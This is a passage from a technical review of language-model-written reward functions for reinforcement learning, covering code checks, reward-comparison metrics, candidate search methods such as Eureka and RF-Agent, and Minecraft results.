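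Their proof that the best policy stays the same omits the condition that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. This probably did no harm in their experiments. If every episode runs for 500 steps at γ = 0.99, the leftover term is less than 1% of the final potential, or about 0.02 for a potential of 3. If the agent can die on step 10, the leftover term would be about 90% of the final potential, so code for such a game should set the final potential to zero.

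### Dividing by the size of recent returns

A training program can also rescale rewards after the model has written them. Li and colleagues do this in Auto MC-Reward, on top of the sign rule. After each batch of experience, their program averages the absolute values of the returns, mixes the result with the previous average, and divides every reward by the new average:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.7 \times \text{mean}(|G|) + 0.3 \times m_{\text{old}}, \qquad r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r}{\max(m_{\text{new}}, 1)}$$

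Suppose the earlier average is 10 and the returns in the new batch average 40. The new average is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.032 and a reward of 0.1 becomes 0.0032. Li and colleagues call 0.7 a momentum parameter, but in their formula it is the weight on the new batch, whereas momentum usually means the weight on the old average. The average therefore adapts quickly, rising to 37.3 if the next batch also averages 40.

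Taking absolute values prevents good and bad episodes from cancelling out, since returns of 40 and −40 then average 40 instead of 0. The floor of 1 prevents the program from enlarging any reward. Without it, an agent whose returns averaged 0.01 would have its rewards multiplied by 100, and an accidental reward early in training could cause a huge update.

The sign rule limits each reward to 1.1, but returns can still differ greatly between tasks. At γ = 0.99, an agent that gets 0.1 on every step has a return of up to 10, while one that gets nothing until it reaches a distant goal has a return near 0. Dividing by the average return brings these returns closer together, so the same learning rate can suit both tasks.

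Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so it can't fix a badly balanced reward function. If wandering earns more than finding a cow before the division, it still earns more afterwards.

The divisor changes between batches, which can disturb learning. In the example above, when the divisor rises from 10 to 31, the value of a state with a future return of 20 falls from 2 to 0.65, so the agent's existing estimate becomes about three times too high. Smaller rewards also give relatively more influence to loss terms with fixed weights, such as the penalty for departing from the imitation policy, unless the program rescales its learning targets as well.

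Researchers training agents on Atari games faced the same problem a decade earlier, since scores range from single points in some games to thousands in others. DeepMind's 2013 agent replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so the same learning rate could be used for all games.

The agent that kept its true rewards in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* used a method called Pop-Art, in which the network's output n(s) stands for a return of

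$$V(s) = \sigma\,n(s) + \mu$$

where μ and σ are running estimates of the average and spread of the returns. When these estimates change, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that V(s) stays the same. For example, if μ is 0 and σ is 10, an output of 2 stands for a return of 20. If σ then rises to 40, the program divides the last layer's weights by 4, the output becomes 0.5, and it still stands for 20. Li and colleagues' formula has no such correction.

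The last table compares the methods by who sets the size of the rewards and whether policies keep their ranking.

| Method | Who or what sets the size | Does the ranking of policies stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential terms | The model, through weights and temperatures | No |
| Scalable bonus and penalty | The model | Not guaranteed |
| Progress used directly as reward | The model | No |
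| Progress with visit counts | A fixed formula, with a weight set by people | Not guaranteed, but the bonus fades with repeated visits |
| Progress as a potential | The model, but its values cancel over an episode | Yes, if the final potential is zero |
| Division by the average return | The agent's recent returns | Yes, for any fixed divisor |
| Sign rule or Atari clipping | A fixed rule | Only if all nonzero rewards have the same size |
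| Pop-Art | The task's own rewards, with learning targets rescaled | Yes |

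## Checking reward code before training

Well-chosen reward sizes don't help if the code crashes or looks for a block that doesn't exist. It is best to find such mistakes before training, the step that takes the most time and hardware. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full training run in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

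### Does the code run?

The first check is whether the code parses. Python parses a whole program before running it, so a missing bracket causes an error before any code runs. A misspelled variable, or a number where the code expects a list, causes an error only when that line runs, so the next check is to call the function on made-up inputs and see whether it returns a number.

Wang and colleagues do this in a sandbox, where the code can use only `math` and a few basic functions such as `abs`, `min` and `len`, so it can't easily open a file or load another library. This guards against accidents, but Python has well-known ways around such restrictions. If the function fails, they send the error message back to the model, which gets up to three more tries. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues call each function on random states and actions, and send any error message back to the model until the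 function passes.

Tests with made-up inputs check only the lines of code that those inputs cause to run. In the function for finding diamonds, the lines about getting nearer run only if a diamond is in view on two successive steps. A test in which the agent sees only stone would miss a typo in those lines, and the code might crash only hours into training. Li and colleagues therefore also send GPT-4 the traceback (Python's report of which line failed and why) when the code fails in the game itself. They mention misread inputs, list positions that don't exist and missing dictionary entries as typical causes.

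Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, warn that a model that is shown the error may change the function's logic to get rid of it. For example, the easiest way to fix a penalty that crashes is to delete it. They instead discard the failed code and ask for a new function. Eureka requests many functions at once, so that at least one is likely to run.

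A function that runs can still reward the wrong thing. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes the same problem in Code-as-Monitor, a system in which a model writes code to monitor a robot for violated constraints. The system confirms that the code runs but doesn't check whether it matches the task's requirements. Reward flooding, one of the two most common faults that Wang and colleagues found when they audited model-written functions, raises no error.

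### The Reward Critic

To catch mistakes of meaning, Li and colleagues have GPT-4 review each function in a separate call, which they name the Reward Critic. The prompt repeats the task description, the list of inputs and the facts about the game. In it, they ask GPT-4 to take the game's rules into account and to check that the function meets the stated requirements, that the comments and the code agree, and that the format matches a template. They also include a numbered instruction saying that GPT-4 doesn't need to check the function against the task description.

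The prompt allows GPT-4 to judge a line of code by its comment, "but do only rely on the comments", which is surely a typo for "do not only rely". GPT-4 may well have guessed the intended meaning.

The reply must be in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with three entries: `reasoning`, `success` (true or false) and `critique`. If `success` is false, GPT-4, as designer, receives the reasoning and critique and writes a new version, which goes back for review. This cycle runs up to three times. In the published pseudocode, GPT-4 revises the code once more after a third rejection, and training starts with that version without another review.

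Li and colleagues give an example of a mistake the review is meant to catch. After an agent dies in lava, GPT-4 might add a penalty that checks for "magma" when the game's term is "lava". The penalty would never apply to lava, and no error would appear. Success on the diamond task was modestly higher when code was reviewed for such mistakes.

A simple program could do this part of the job by comparing every block name in the code with a short list of the blocks that matter for the task. That list would catch the mistake, but a list of every block in the game would not, because Minecraft 1.11, the version used here, also has a magma block.

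### Two approvals in the printed transcript

In the exchange with the swapped weights, from the appendix to Auto MC-Reward, GPT-4's reviews caught some errors and missed others. The first version of the diamond function reads a saved health value before one exists, so it would crash on the first step. GPT-4 found this bug in review and added the missing check. Calling the function once with an empty `GLOBAL_DATA`, as at the start of any run, would have exposed the bug without a review.

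GPT-4 approved the second version. After one of the trained agents died in lava, GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view and approved that version too.

As printed, both approved versions still have the swapped weights. Their test for reaching the diamond also requires a distance under 1 metre, while the task description says under 2. Both mistakes were already in the first version.

The instructions explain why the review missed the wrong distance, since the 2-metre goal appears only in the task description, which the review could ignore. They don't explain why it missed the swapped weights, because the correct last line appears twice in the review prompt, once among the requirements and once in the template that GPT-4 had to compare with the code. In its two approvals, GPT-4 wrote that the function meets the requirements and then listed the events it covers, such as death and getting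 closer to the diamond, but such a list can be complete even when the arithmetic is wrong.

If an episode ends once the agent is within 2 metres of a diamond, the agent never gets close enough to collect the reward for reaching it.

A few test steps with known answers would have caught both mistakes. The table compares the rewards the prompt calls for with those from the third version as printed.

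| Test step | Reward the prompt calls for | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond 10 m away, 0.2 m nearer than before | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Diamond 1.5 m away, distance unchanged | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lava in view, nothing else happening | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| The agent loses its last health | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The last row shows that the choice of test steps matters. Death makes both signs negative, so swapping the weights changes nothing.

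The printed code may contain a misprint. Li and colleagues also give the success distance as 1 metre in one part of the paper and 2 metres in another, so GPT-4 may have written this code for an earlier prompt. The finished function, which they print separately, is correct on both points. Three reviews of one function are also too few to estimate how often GPT-4 approves faulty code. Still, there is no reason to rely on a model's approval when four test steps can settle the question.

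### What a person can see in the code

A person can find a wrong name, a swapped weight or a wrong distance by comparing the code with the prompt, but predicting how an agent trained on the code will behave is much harder.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 people who had studied or worked on reinforcement learning. The task was a 4×4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a few numbers define each reward function. Participants saw two functions at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes, and chose the function they thought fitted the expert's preferences better.

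With only the functions and the ranking, the participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, while three were right every time. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The researchers chose pairs that differed in scale or range, or that looked right one step at a time, so ordinary pairs may be easier, but most model-written reward functions are far more complicated than these.

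Reading reward code is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. In Auto MC-Reward, the lava penalty is easy to read, yet it led agents to stare at the ceiling. Someone who knows this can look back at the code and see that it happened because the penalty depends on what is in view.

Checking reward code predicts more accurately when it includes some simple arithmetic. For each positive term, a reader can ask whether the agent could collect it repeatedly and how much it would add up to over an episode. A reader can see within a minute that the cow function's reward for moving fails this test.

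### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

People usually check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. The agent may behave badly because the learning algorithm failed, or behave well even though the reward function is wrong. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, an agent trained on a reward that ranks A first but C above B will still go to A, and the mistake will only show when A is unreachable.

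Their alternative, the EPIC distance (for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison"), compares two reward functions directly on a sample of transitions, where a transition is a move from state s to state s′ by action a. The first step removes any potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and 𝔼 for the average over them. A potential changes the reward for a transition by an amount that depends on the starting state s, plus an amount that depends on the next state s′. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the first amount, and the term for leaving s′ cancels the second.

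The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards across the sample, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for two functions that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits the return an agent can lose by training on one when the other is the true one. The limit is loose. At γ = 0.99 it is at least 1,600 times the distance times the typical size of a reward, and it grows if the sample seldom includes the transitions that trained agents make. In their experiments, the distance still predicted how well training would go.

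The method needs a true reward function for comparison, and people usually ask a language model for reward code because they don't have a good one. A game's sparse reward could be used instead, but then a helpful bonus for picking up a key would count as an error. Code that saves values between steps is also a problem, because its reward depends on more than one transition unless the saved values count as part of the state.

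*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used EPIC to compare a task's true reward with one from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The CLIP reward came directly from the network's output, not from code written by a model. No study appears to have used EPIC on reward code written by a language model.

### Checking the order of recorded episodes

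People who can't write down a true reward can often say which of two episodes they prefer. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, measures how well a reward function agrees with such preferences (a trajectory is the record of an episode). For each pair of episodes that a person has compared, a program calculates both returns and checks whether the preferred episode has the higher one. The score is

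$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ those that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the paper's example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the function's ranking matches most people's on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

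When participants in the grid study could see this score for each function, they chose the better function 93% of the time. The test favored the score, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure the researchers used to judge the trained agents.

Preferences can also come from the task itself, because a successful episode should score higher than a failed one. Sun and colleagues use this rule to decide whether to train on a revised function. They first train an agent on the original version to collect episodes. When the model revises the function, they recalculate the rewards for those episodes. If too few successes outscore the failures, they skip training and tell the model what went wrong. *PROF* (2025), which learns from recorded data alone, uses a similar rule. It ranks reward functions by how often an expert's episodes outscore the other recorded episodes and noisy copies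 of the expert's episodes.

Sun and colleagues divide each return by the length of the episode, because failed episodes often run longer and so collect more reward. But this extra reward is what can train an agent to avoid finishing. The cow function would pass their test. Walking up to a cow returns 4.6 over 50 steps, or 0.092 per step, and wandering returns 10 over 2,000 steps, or 0.005 per step. Success scores higher per step, but training an agent to maximise its return would favour wandering. Comparing the returns without dividing them by episode length reveals the problem.

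Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried using the coefficient to filter model-written rewards, also with averages per step. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions in each round, and only the five highest-scoring ones were used in training. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences by comparing videos and driving data from earlier agents. It agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%).

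The filter probably did little, as the researchers acknowledge. It predicted which agents would turn out better only when it had about 100 preferences, but each round produced ten, so it had only 30 in the last of the four rounds. Even the figure of 100 may be optimistic, because the researchers tested the predictions on preferences that included the ones used to compute the scores.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used the coefficient to grade reward functions that Gemini 3 wrote for pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. It compared each function with the true reward on 500 episodes. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often did not improve agreement.

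Scores were better when the language model wrote only the quantities to measure, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. A program then made up pairs of outcomes without running an agent in the environment. A simulated person or a language model chose between the outcomes in each pair, and the program fitted the weights of the quantities to those choices. A person can probably choose between fewer critical cases and a milder lockdown more easily than they can decide whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.5.

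All of these scores depend on which episodes are in the sample. Muslimani and colleagues recommend episodes with clearly different behaviour, and found that 12 gave nearly the same results as 1,200 in their small grid. Before any agent has trained on a new reward function, the sample may contain no example of the behaviour that the function accidentally rewards. A designer can script some likely behaviours, such as standing still, walking in circles and dying at once, and check that each earns a lower return than a success. This check would have exposed the cow function before training, but the designer would have had to think of looking at the ceiling in order to script it.

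## Searching over many candidate reward functions

Checks before training can catch faulty code, but they can't show which of several working reward functions will train the best agent. The most direct test is to train an agent on each function and keep the function whose agent does best. Ma and colleagues built Eureka on this idea in October 2023, and most later systems use the same general method.

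### How Eureka worked

A script extracted the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, left out any existing reward function, and put the code in GPT-4's prompt with a short description of the task. GPT-4 then wrote 16 reward functions independently of one another. Even if each function had a 70% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash was only about 0.3%.

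PPO trained one agent on each working reward function, and a separate program, the fitness function, scored the trained agent. For a four-legged robot that had to run, the score was the distance covered per step. For most tasks with robot hands, it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. GPT-4 then received the best reward function with a report on its training and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task.

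Ma and colleagues call this report reward reflection. It listed the value of each reward term at intervals during training, next to the task score. The score shows how well the agent did, and the term values give GPT-4 some idea why. They also prompted GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stayed near zero, and to rescale any term much larger than the others. When they removed the term values from the report, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 functions also gave better results than 32 first attempts, so the benefit of the second round did not come only from extra samples.

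### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 with a pair of robot hands. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83% of them. That figure seems to count ties as wins, because in the breakdown Eureka's rewards were equal or better on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

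The average improvement was 52% on this scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score. A method that does no better than that result gets 0, and one that matches the human reward gets 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 to keep a few huge ratios from dominating the average. They used PPO settings tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

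Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's reward functions with the human-written ones on the Isaac Gym tasks. Most correlated weakly, and more weakly on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still trained much better agents. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design. That may be too strong, because they correlated the raw rewards, whereas the EPIC distance removes potential-based shaping first. But the result is a good reason not to judge a reward function by its resemblance to a human-written one.

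### Trees of candidates and pools of modules

Eureka's prompt includes only the latest best function from earlier rounds. Later systems mostly change which past candidates are shown to the model and how those candidates are altered. REvolve keeps a population of functions and combines good ones. R\*, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), creates a quarter of each batch by inserting a term from one function into another, without calling a language model.

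*RF-Agent*, from February 2026, arranges the candidates in a tree, where each function is a child of the one it revises. To decide which to revise next, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

Q combines the function's score with the best scores among its descendants. N is the number of visits to that branch, so the square root is larger for branches the search has visited less often. v comes from the language model's rating of how well the function matches the way an expert would do the task. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks to zero, so the search explores early and concentrates on high scores later.

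The model then writes eight new functions. Two change the structure of the chosen function, two change its numbers, and two use terms from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree. For the seventh, the model reviews the sequence of revisions that led to the chosen function, and the eighth must have a different structure. When the model could make only the first two kinds of change, results fell by 18% on a running task and 16% on a hand task.

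*MLREF*, from August 2026, keeps a pool of reward terms, called modules, instead of whole functions. Each module has a name, a description and code, and a reward function is a weighted sum of up to five modules. In each of nine rounds, the model proposes three revised pools. The program discards any pool whose agent scores too far below the best score yet and merges the rest, keeping the better version where two modules share a name. If it discards all three, it goes back to the previous pool. Three complete runs take 81 trainings, about as many as one Eureka search.

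The module weights come partly from the language model and partly from how closely each module's reward tracked the task score during training. A high correlation doesn't show that a module helped, because a reward for staying upright may rise as a robot learns to run even if the robot didn't need that reward to learn.

Both papers report clear leads on average over seven Isaac Gym tasks, but much of each lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The human reward barely works there (0.11, against 0.04 for the sparse reward). The normalised score divides by the difference, only 0.07, so a success rate of 0.997 becomes a score of almost 14. The table gives the published averages and, in brackets, averages recalculated from the published task scores without the cabinet.

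| Language model | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 (0.83) | 0.67 (0.88) | 1.70 (1.25) | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 (1.19) | 2.03 (1.11) | 2.68 (1.34) | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 (1.64) | not tested | 2.62 (1.49) | 3.29 (1.56) |

The 0.67 for REvolve looks like an error, because its seven task scores average about 1.06. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent still leads with the two older models, but Eureka comes first with the newest. On ten hand tasks with the newest model, MLREF had the highest average success rate (0.71, against 0.66 for Eureka and 0.65 for RF-Agent). Eureka was best on five of those tasks, RF-Agent on three and MLREF on two. A better language model seems to have helped Eureka more than either new search method would have. Researchers still use Eureka as a baseline, as in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation,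 Verification, and Revision* (2026), which ran it with GPT-6 Astra.

Training with the candidate rewards takes far more resources than calling the language model. For one running task, RF-Agent's calls to GPT-4o-mini cost $0.32 and Eureka's cost $0.18. The 80 training runs for an Isaac Gym task took an average of nine hours on four consumer graphics cards, and the 512 training runs for a hand task took 40 hours. RF-Agent's developers name the repeated training as their method's main limitation.

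### What the search optimises

The fitness function is a second reward function, which the search optimises indirectly. The agent maximises the reward computed by the language model's code, and the search keeps whichever code leads to the highest fitness score. This is worth doing when success is easy to check but hard to learn from, as in DoorKey.

The search also optimises any flaw in the score. One of the hand tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function that Ma and colleagues print for it checks only whether the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket. An agent that holds the kettle there without tipping it gets the full score, so the search does not favour reward functions that lead to pouring. RF-Agent's 100% success on this task in MLREF's tests is therefore not evidence that any water reached the bucket.

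A correct score can also be useless for selection. If all 16 agents in a round fail, they all score 0, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Early functions for hard tasks often score close to zero, so RF-Agent includes the model's own rating of each function.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the reward-writing model itself on the scores its functions lead to, so any flaw in the score affects the model's weights as well as the choice of function.

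### People as judges

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score with human preferences. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward functions, and a person watches a video of each trained agent and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the code for both, the values of their terms, and a description of how the best function has changed from round to round. The whole process takes a total of 49 pairwise comparisons between videos.

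In the first tests, a program replaced the person and picked the agents with the highest and lowest task scores. The results were close to Eureka's with the same number of candidates. This shows that the model can improve its functions without seeing numerical scores, but the program's choices were always correct. Five volunteers then made the choices instead. The table gives the highest task score from five experiments.

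| Task | No feedback | Simulated choices | Volunteers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (closer to 0 is better) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged robot running | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid running | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand turning an object | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand turning an object | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The volunteers' choices helped on some tasks and made almost no difference on the humanoid and Allegro Hand tasks. The differences are small compared with the variation between experiments, so this is modest evidence that real preferences work.

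The method is more convincing when the task is to make a humanoid robot jump like a person, which has no obvious score. Most early agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This got the robot off the ground, so one of these agents would have scored highest on height. The volunteer chose an agent that tried to jump with both legs but failed to leave the ground, and later versions learned to bend both knees and jump. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final agent to the one trained with the best of 180 reward functions written without feedback.

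People can judge an agent only on behavior they can see. Yu, Tan and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random speed commands, because viewers couldn't tell from the video whether it obeyed. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while the agents trained. A vision-language model can judge the agents without anyone having to wait, and Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used one in Gran Turismo to choose the best agent after each round.

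### Metrics written by the model

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, in which the language model writes both the reward functions and the code that scores them. From a description of the system and the goal, the model proposes a measure of success and writes code to calculate it from recordings of the trained agents. Additional code ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this process to create three independent evaluators, and their combined votes determine the best of the eight candidates in each round.

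The researchers used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to run the whole search ten times for each of five tasks. They then retrained agents on each task's ten resulting functions with four new seeds and measured these agents with metrics of their own. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that used those metrics during the search.

| Task | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 | With the researchers' metrics, average of 10 |
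|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |

On average, a single LEARN-Opt search produced a worse reward function than the one supplied with the simulator. Eureka's average was also worse, on all five tasks. The best of ten searches often beat the original, so the researchers recommend running several. But they used their own metrics to identify the best one. Someone without a trusted score would need another way to choose, and the paper doesn't test whether LEARN-Opt's judges could do it.

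The last column shows the effect of a trusted score. The score helped a great deal with the four-legged robot and the quadcopter, but hardly at all with the humanoid and the cabinet. Pole balancing got worse.

### The best of many noisy runs

Most of these searches train one agent per candidate, but the same reward function can produce quite different agents with different random seeds. The top-scoring function is therefore probably good, and a lucky seed probably also raised its score.

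Luck can add a lot to the best score in a search. In RF-Agent's tests, agents trained on Eureka's final function for the running robot averaged 5.77, with a standard deviation of 0.85 between seeds. If a search tried 80 functions that were all exactly this good, and the scores followed a bell curve, the highest score would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, or 7.8. That is higher than the human reward's 6.75, even though every function in the search averages only 5.77. It is more realistic to assume that the functions also differ in true quality. If they differ by as much as luck varies, about half of the winner's apparent lead is luck.

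*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) retested the three finalists from each of two searches for intrinsic rewards, which an agent receives for things like novelty instead of for the task itself. One search used CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on candidates near the best ones found so far, and the other sampled at random. With ten new seeds per task instead of three, all three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than before, and all three random finalists scored higher. The best random finalist ended up ahead, 0.632 to 0.596, although CMA-ES had led during the search. Luck in selection explains the lower scores but not the higher ones, and the new seeds may have suited some candidates better.

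Researchers usually correct for inflated search scores by training new agents on the chosen function. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final function, and RF-Agent used five seeds that its search had not used. This removes most of the inflation from the published results, but it doesn't help if the search chose the wrong function. MLREF reports signs of this problem. In tests with parts of its system removed, the search often chose functions that scored well at first but worse in the final test.

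LEARN-Opt used the same seed for every training run in its searches, and its reward functions did worse on other seeds. For the cabinet, the average was 0.36 on the search seed and 0.15 on new ones. Anyone who wants to reuse a reward function needs the result on new seeds, but if the goal is only one good agent, the one from the search can be kept after testing it from many starting positions, even if the function would fail in another training run.

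Noise also makes it hard to rank the search methods. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that errors from noisy selection can be as large as the differences between algorithms. In MLREF's tests, Eureka scored 0.57 on lifting a pot, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so a few seeds could change which method looks best.

### Reward code the model may have seen

The human-written rewards for these benchmarks are on GitHub. A language model trained on them might reproduce them with small changes, and the search would then tune a human design.

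Ma and colleagues reply that both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends. This was a reasonable defence in 2023, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were trained on later text, which for DeepSeek could include Eureka's published code. Versions of some tasks, such as making a humanoid run, also existed before Isaac Gym. The weak correlation with the human rewards is a better reply, since copied code should correlate strongly, but it doesn't apply to the models used since.

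Yu, Tan and colleagues point out that 30 functions written without feedback did worse than ICPL. This shows that feedback helps, but it doesn't rule out that the model started from memorised code. Even without feedback, GPT-4 solved the cabinet task almost perfectly.

RF-Agent's developers offer the most direct test, two new tasks for the four-legged robot. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods had these success rates.

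| New task | Sparse reward | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on its back | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Run to a checkpoint and return | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The models wrote useful rewards for these exact tasks, even though they could not have copied finished ones from the benchmark. But the robot and its variables were familiar, and Text2Reward's published examples include a four-legged robot lying on its back. Memorisation is probably not the main reason these methods work, but it may well make comparisons with human experts too favourable to the models. It matters less when comparing search methods that use the same model.

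### From simulated robots to slower games

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots, in simulators that run thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics card. Ma and colleagues say that this makes learning up to a thousand times faster. At that speed, a search of 80 candidates is practical. In Gran Turismo, where a training run takes ten days, the same search would take more than two years on one set of machines.

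The time required is less extreme in Minecraft. Auto MC-Reward trains each agent on about three and a half hours of play, so testing 80 candidates would take about 12 days of game time, which could be split across several copies of the game. But those agents can already play competently when training starts, and an agent learning from scratch might need far longer before its score was informative.

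For the method to work in such games, a short training run would have to predict the result of a long one. MLREF already relies on this, since it trains candidates for 3,000 rounds of PPO and the final agents for 20,000. Some candidates would also have to succeed within the short run. A game's own score or a success check could serve as the fitness function, but results would have to vary less by chance than in MineDojo, where success at milking a cow varied by about 40 points between seeds. Training five agents per candidate would reduce the noise but require five times as much training.

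A smaller search may be more practical. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, screens candidates with correlation scores that take little compute before training any agents. Wang and colleagues had the model write three reward functions for the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle, trained an agent on each for 500 episodes, and then trained a new agent on the best function for 3,000. These agents succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 58.3% for agents trained on the first function the model wrote and 97.6% when the model instead revised its function after seeing the agent's results.

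## Results in Minecraft, Atari and other games

Auto MC-Reward needs far fewer training runs than a search over many candidate reward functions. Li and colleagues train one agent, have GPT-4 analyze its failures and revise the reward code, and then train the next agent with the revised code.

### What the Minecraft agents knew before training

These agents all started from VPT, a model that had learned Minecraft by imitating YouTube videos. Li and colleagues then trained it to imitate GITM (Ghost in the Minecraft), a system in which a language model plans and hand-written scripts carry out the plan. All 153 hours of GITM's recordings came from attempts to mine a diamond. The resulting agent could walk, dig and look for diamonds before it received any reward, but it had learned nothing from the recordings about finding cows.

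Reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 frames, with the penalty for departing from the imitation policy. A diamond episode can last 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes of play, so the whole run equals about four full-length episodes. Many episodes end sooner, in death or success, but this is still very little time to learn to search a cave, so the reward mostly has to correct habits the agent already has.

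The comparison includes a scripted agent that moves in one direction with occasional turns, the imitation agent without further training, and agents trained by PPO on other rewards. Curiosity rewards an agent for reaching new parts of the environment. Self-imitation trains it to repeat past actions that led to high rewards. MineCLIP is a network that scores how well an image of the game matches a text description of the task. The table gives success rates.

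| Agent | Finds a diamond | Reaches a tree | Reaches a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 18.6% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Sparse reward | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| Self-imitation | 39.7% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Auto MC-Reward | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

The gain is largest for trees, from 2.5% to 73.4%, but other dense rewards achieve much of it. Even curiosity, which doesn't single out trees, reaches 45.8%. Trees are so rare on the plains that exploring alone makes an agent much more likely to find one. For diamonds, the gain over no reinforcement learning is only 6.3 percentage points. MineCLIP hardly helps with diamonds, which Li and colleagues attribute to underground scenes looking much alike.

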